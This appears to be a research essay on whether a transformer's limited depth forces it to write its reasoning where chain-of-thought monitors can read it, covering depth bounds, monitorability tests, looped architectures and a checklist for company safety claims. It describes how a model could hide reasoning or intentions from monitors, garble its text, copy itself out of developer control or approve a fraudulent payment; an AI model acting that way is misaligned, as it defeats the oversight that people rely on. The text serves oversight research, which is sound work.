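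Premise 3 moves from asymptotic results to a claim about a finite model. Korbak and colleagues support it with Li and colleagues' theorem that a chain of thought makes transformers more powerful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite the result on planning and infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass. Both results concern growing inputs, so neither determines how difficult a task has to be before a particular model must write out its reasoning.

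### What must be written

If a task takes a chain of N dependent steps that can't be shortened, and the model can do at most L of them per pass, the model needs at least N/L passes, rounded up, and at least one written token between each pass and the next. With 10,000 steps and 100 layers, the minimum is 99 tokens. At 17 bits each, they carry fewer than 1,700 bits, about as much as 210 characters of plain text. If the model writes 10,000 tokens in all, as few as 1% of them need to carry the chain.

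Tasks that have to carry a lot of information from one step to the next need more tokens than their depth alone requires. For 500 applications of SHA-1, depth alone requires 399 tokens, but writing down the intermediate results takes about 5,000.

The model reads back its own code, notes and messages as well as the output labelled as reasoning, so any of them can carry intermediate results. The argument therefore supports reading everything the model writes.

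A model of bounded depth can also keep to a decision without writing it down. As a commenter on *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* explains, a model can make a decision in an early layer at one position and use it in later layers at all following positions. This adds no more than about a hundred layers of processing, but the decision can affect the whole text, so a simple intention can last much longer than any hidden chain of reasoning.

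### Written, readable and honest

A bound on depth can show that some information must go through the text, but not that people can understand that information or that the text includes the model's real reasons. Korbak and colleagues note that a model could in principle give its tokens entirely different meanings, and that even on a hard task the visible reasoning might look harmless while the incriminating part stays hidden.

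They expect current models to write readable text because these models first learned to predict human writing. This habit could weaken as developers do more training that rewards only correct final answers. Training the chain of thought directly, for example to make it shorter or less offensive, could make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its decision.

Korbak and colleagues also distinguish between the need to reason in text and the tendency to do so. Models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, and monitors have caught misbehaviour by reading it. But a future model might lose this tendency, and only the need to write depends on depth.

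The depth measure from Sheffield and colleagues can stay the same while a model's written reasoning becomes less readable or less complete. They count written text as a break in the hidden chain if the model learned to produce it from human material, the set of possible tokens hasn't grown to include something new, and no one has modified the model to treat its tokens as a different kind of data. The depth doesn't change if later training happens to garble the text, or if developers train the model to do several formerly written steps in a single pass, which leaves less reasoning in the text. Sheffield and colleagues chose this definition so that a company can calculate the depth before training begins, and they recommend measuring readability separately.

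Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to judge whether text is readable. The first is to check from the training history whether learning from human writing still has more influence than other incentives. The second is to test whether a reader can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text. For example, researchers change some of the prompts, and the reader has to identify the changed ones from the chain of thought. In other tests, the reader has to identify the steps the model used or predict some property of its final answer.

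OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* applies tests of all three types. It scores a monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases it flags by the share of negative cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 90% of positive cases and leaves 80% of negative cases unflagged scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0. The researchers found that monitorability generally improves as models write longer chains of thought. This is encouraging for long tasks, but the researchers observed it in the models they tested, and it doesn't follow from limited depth.

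### Which tasks the argument still covers

Korbak and colleagues leave premise 4 open. They think many of the most severe harms, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, probably require a lot of reasoning. But they expect some dangerous actions won't, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important decisions. For example, a model authorized to approve large payments could approve a fraudulent one with a single token.

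For harms that do require long work, the no-CoT time horizon roughly indicates how long the work must be for the argument to apply. The horizon is about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and probably less than an hour for Astra, so the argument covers tasks that take people many hours or days, if they resemble the benchmark tasks. It gives little assurance about tasks that take people a few minutes.

The horizon isn't a sharp cutoff, even for long tasks. The flat curve that gave Astra a horizon of 2.5 hours would also predict a 32% success rate on a 40-hour task. Nobody has tested tasks that long, so the prediction mainly shows how poorly the data determine where success ends.

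With measurements in place of the asymptotic step, the argument becomes:

1. The model is an ordinary transformer, with no hidden route from late layers back to early ones.
2. When it can't write, it usually fails at a certain kind of task beyond a certain length.
3. The harm in question requires a task of this kind that is much longer.
4. Tests on this model show that monitors can understand its text and find the relevant reasons in it.
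5. Therefore a monitor that reads all the text will probably see part of the reasoning behind the harm.

This version of the argument applies only to the model that was measured. It yields only a probability, but it is useful because it covers the long, deliberate projects that people worry about most.

### The dispute over numbers

The researchers who accept the visible-reasoning argument disagree about how low the depth must be. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, a co-author of Korbak and colleagues' paper, raised the question when reports appeared that Astra uses looped layers. Rauno Arike quotes his post at length in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*

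Irving imagines OpenAI arguing that a looped model is safe because it still writes a token occasionally, with only a low-depth circuit in between. He reports that the circuit-complexity experts he has asked about such arguments so far agree that a limit on depth helps significantly only if it is "very low". He calls a limit in the hundreds a "fake bound", and compares citing such a bound to a company announcing that it monitors the chain of thought without mentioning how often the monitor is wrong.

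Irving presents his view as a guess and doesn't name the experts or say what depth would be low enough. Arike assumes that "hundreds" refers to layers, since existing models already have far more than a hundred serial operations.

Fabien Roger, another co-author of the monitorability paper, set a threshold at the other end of the range. He was forecasting whether early transformative AI will mainly use text to think, and his definition of relying on text allows paths of up to 100,000 serial operations between pieces of text. The text has to make sense to at least some human readers, but it doesn't have to be an honest account of the reasoning.

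Roger counts about 400 serial operations in one pass of GPT-3, so his threshold would allow 250 passes in a row. GPT-3 has 96 layers, which makes 24,000 layers without any readable text. But he counts only about four operations per layer. With Sheffield and colleagues' formula, GPT-3's width of 12,288 and its 2,048-token window, one pass has a depth of

96 · (4·14 + 11 + 17) = 8,064.

By that count, 100,000 operations allow only 12 passes, or about 1,200 layers. The number of layers allowed by the same threshold therefore varies by a factor of about 20 depending on how one counts operations. Even the stricter count allows several times as many layers as an ordinary transformer with about a hundred layers, which is already in the range that Irving calls fake.

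Arike finds Irving's conclusion plausible. He cites experiments in which open models with 1.3 times as many layers had twice the no-CoT horizon. At that rate, a model with twice the layers would have about six times the horizon. Arike warns that the figure is uncertain because the experiments had several confounding factors. He also expects repeated layers to help less than additional ones.

Arike nevertheless finds OpenAI's statement about Astra's depth reassuring, because he thinks models of that depth must still use the chain of thought for complex tasks. His main worry is that developers could later add many more loops.

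He also cites Joey Yudelson's rough estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on one benchmark. If the 1.3 figure held over that range, the same increase in layers would multiply the no-CoT horizon by more than 100. Both numbers are too uncertain to rely on, but they suggest that a model's ability to solve longer puzzles may grow much faster with depth than its ability to evade monitors. However, Arike says that the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 lowered his estimate of how much hidden reasoning a model would need to undermine oversight.

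Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research emphasise the difference between current transformers and architectures with long hidden chains. They note that developers have so far obtained longer reasoning mostly by letting models write more, not by making them deeper. But they don't regard small increases in depth as harmless. They point out that doubling depth with loops would add as much depth as years of ordinary growth, and that OpenAI has reported substantially lower monitorability for Astra than for its earlier models. The researchers don't know the cause, but think greater depth may have contributed.

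Irving is right about what theorems can establish, since the known lower bounds for threshold circuits exclude almost nothing at realistic depths and input lengths. No known theorem shows that a model with 100 layers must write out a week-long project. Arike and Redwood Research make a claim about trained models, which fail at many long tasks when they can't write, so both positions can be true. The practical limit may therefore change when training improves, even if depth stays the same. In the test from *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, Astra followed chains of arithmetic about three times as long as any other OpenAI model could without writing.

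For this reason, Redwood Research proposes that, besides publishing a model's depth, companies report whether a new architecture improves the model's abilities without a chain of thought more than its general abilities, and test whether the model can reason without showing its reasoning. Outside experts would review the evidence about every six months.

### The opposite error

Someone who has understood why the TC0 theorem doesn't apply to a capped model may draw too strong a conclusion from it:

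1. A deployed model reads at most a fixed number of tokens.
2. Every problem with inputs up to that length lies in AC0.
3. Therefore no complexity class rules out any task for this model.
4. Therefore the model may be able to do any task in one pass, and its limited depth is no reason to expect written reasoning.

The first three statements are correct. The fourth is mistaken because the existence of some circuit, such as a table of all the answers, doesn't show that a network of this size could produce them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly warn against saying that a system does no sophisticated serial reasoning just because a table could reproduce its answers.

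Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions for inputs of bounded length work because the steps of state tracking and graph connectivity can be merged. But for planning over 1,000 steps with random outcomes, where later rewards matter as much as early ones, the standard method takes 1,000 rounds. No one has shown how to fit those rounds into 100 layers for an arbitrary environment of useful size. Nobody has proved that it can't be done, but it would be unreasonable to assume that a trained model does it.

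Tests of actual models also show limits. Without written reasoning, Astra still fails most sudoku and KenKen puzzles, although these are short and people can solve them with patience. A company that believed there were no such limits might stop trying to keep its models' reasoning readable, and lose evidence that is still useful for long tasks.

### A checklist for one claim

Suppose a company says, "Our model has 100 layers, so it is in TC0 and can't carry out a week-long harmful project without revealing the plan in its chain of thought." These questions help to judge the claim.

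| Question | Answer for this claim |
|---|---|
| Does the theorem apply at the model's input length? | No. It concerns inputs that grow without limit, so the company should drop the reference to TC0. |
| How many dependent steps fit in one pass? | About 100 if each takes a layer, and far more if the network can merge them. |
| Could training have stored part of the work? | Yes. A week-long project contains many routine parts that the model may do from learned rules. |
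| Can hidden vectors get from late layers back to early ones? | The number of layers doesn't settle this. The company has to disclose any loops with a shared cache, feedback or stored vectors. |
| How well does the model do similar tasks without writing? | The company has to measure this. With a horizon of 30 minutes, a 40-hour project would be 80 times as long. |
| Can monitors understand the text and find the real reasons in it? | This requires tests on the finished model, because later training can change how it writes. |
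| Could a short action cause the same harm? | Possibly. Redwood Research advises monitoring actions as well as reasoning. |

If the disclosures and tests turn out well, the company could defend a weaker claim: "Our model usually fails at projects of this length when it can't write, and monitors usually understand what it writes, so reading all of its output will probably reveal part of the plan."
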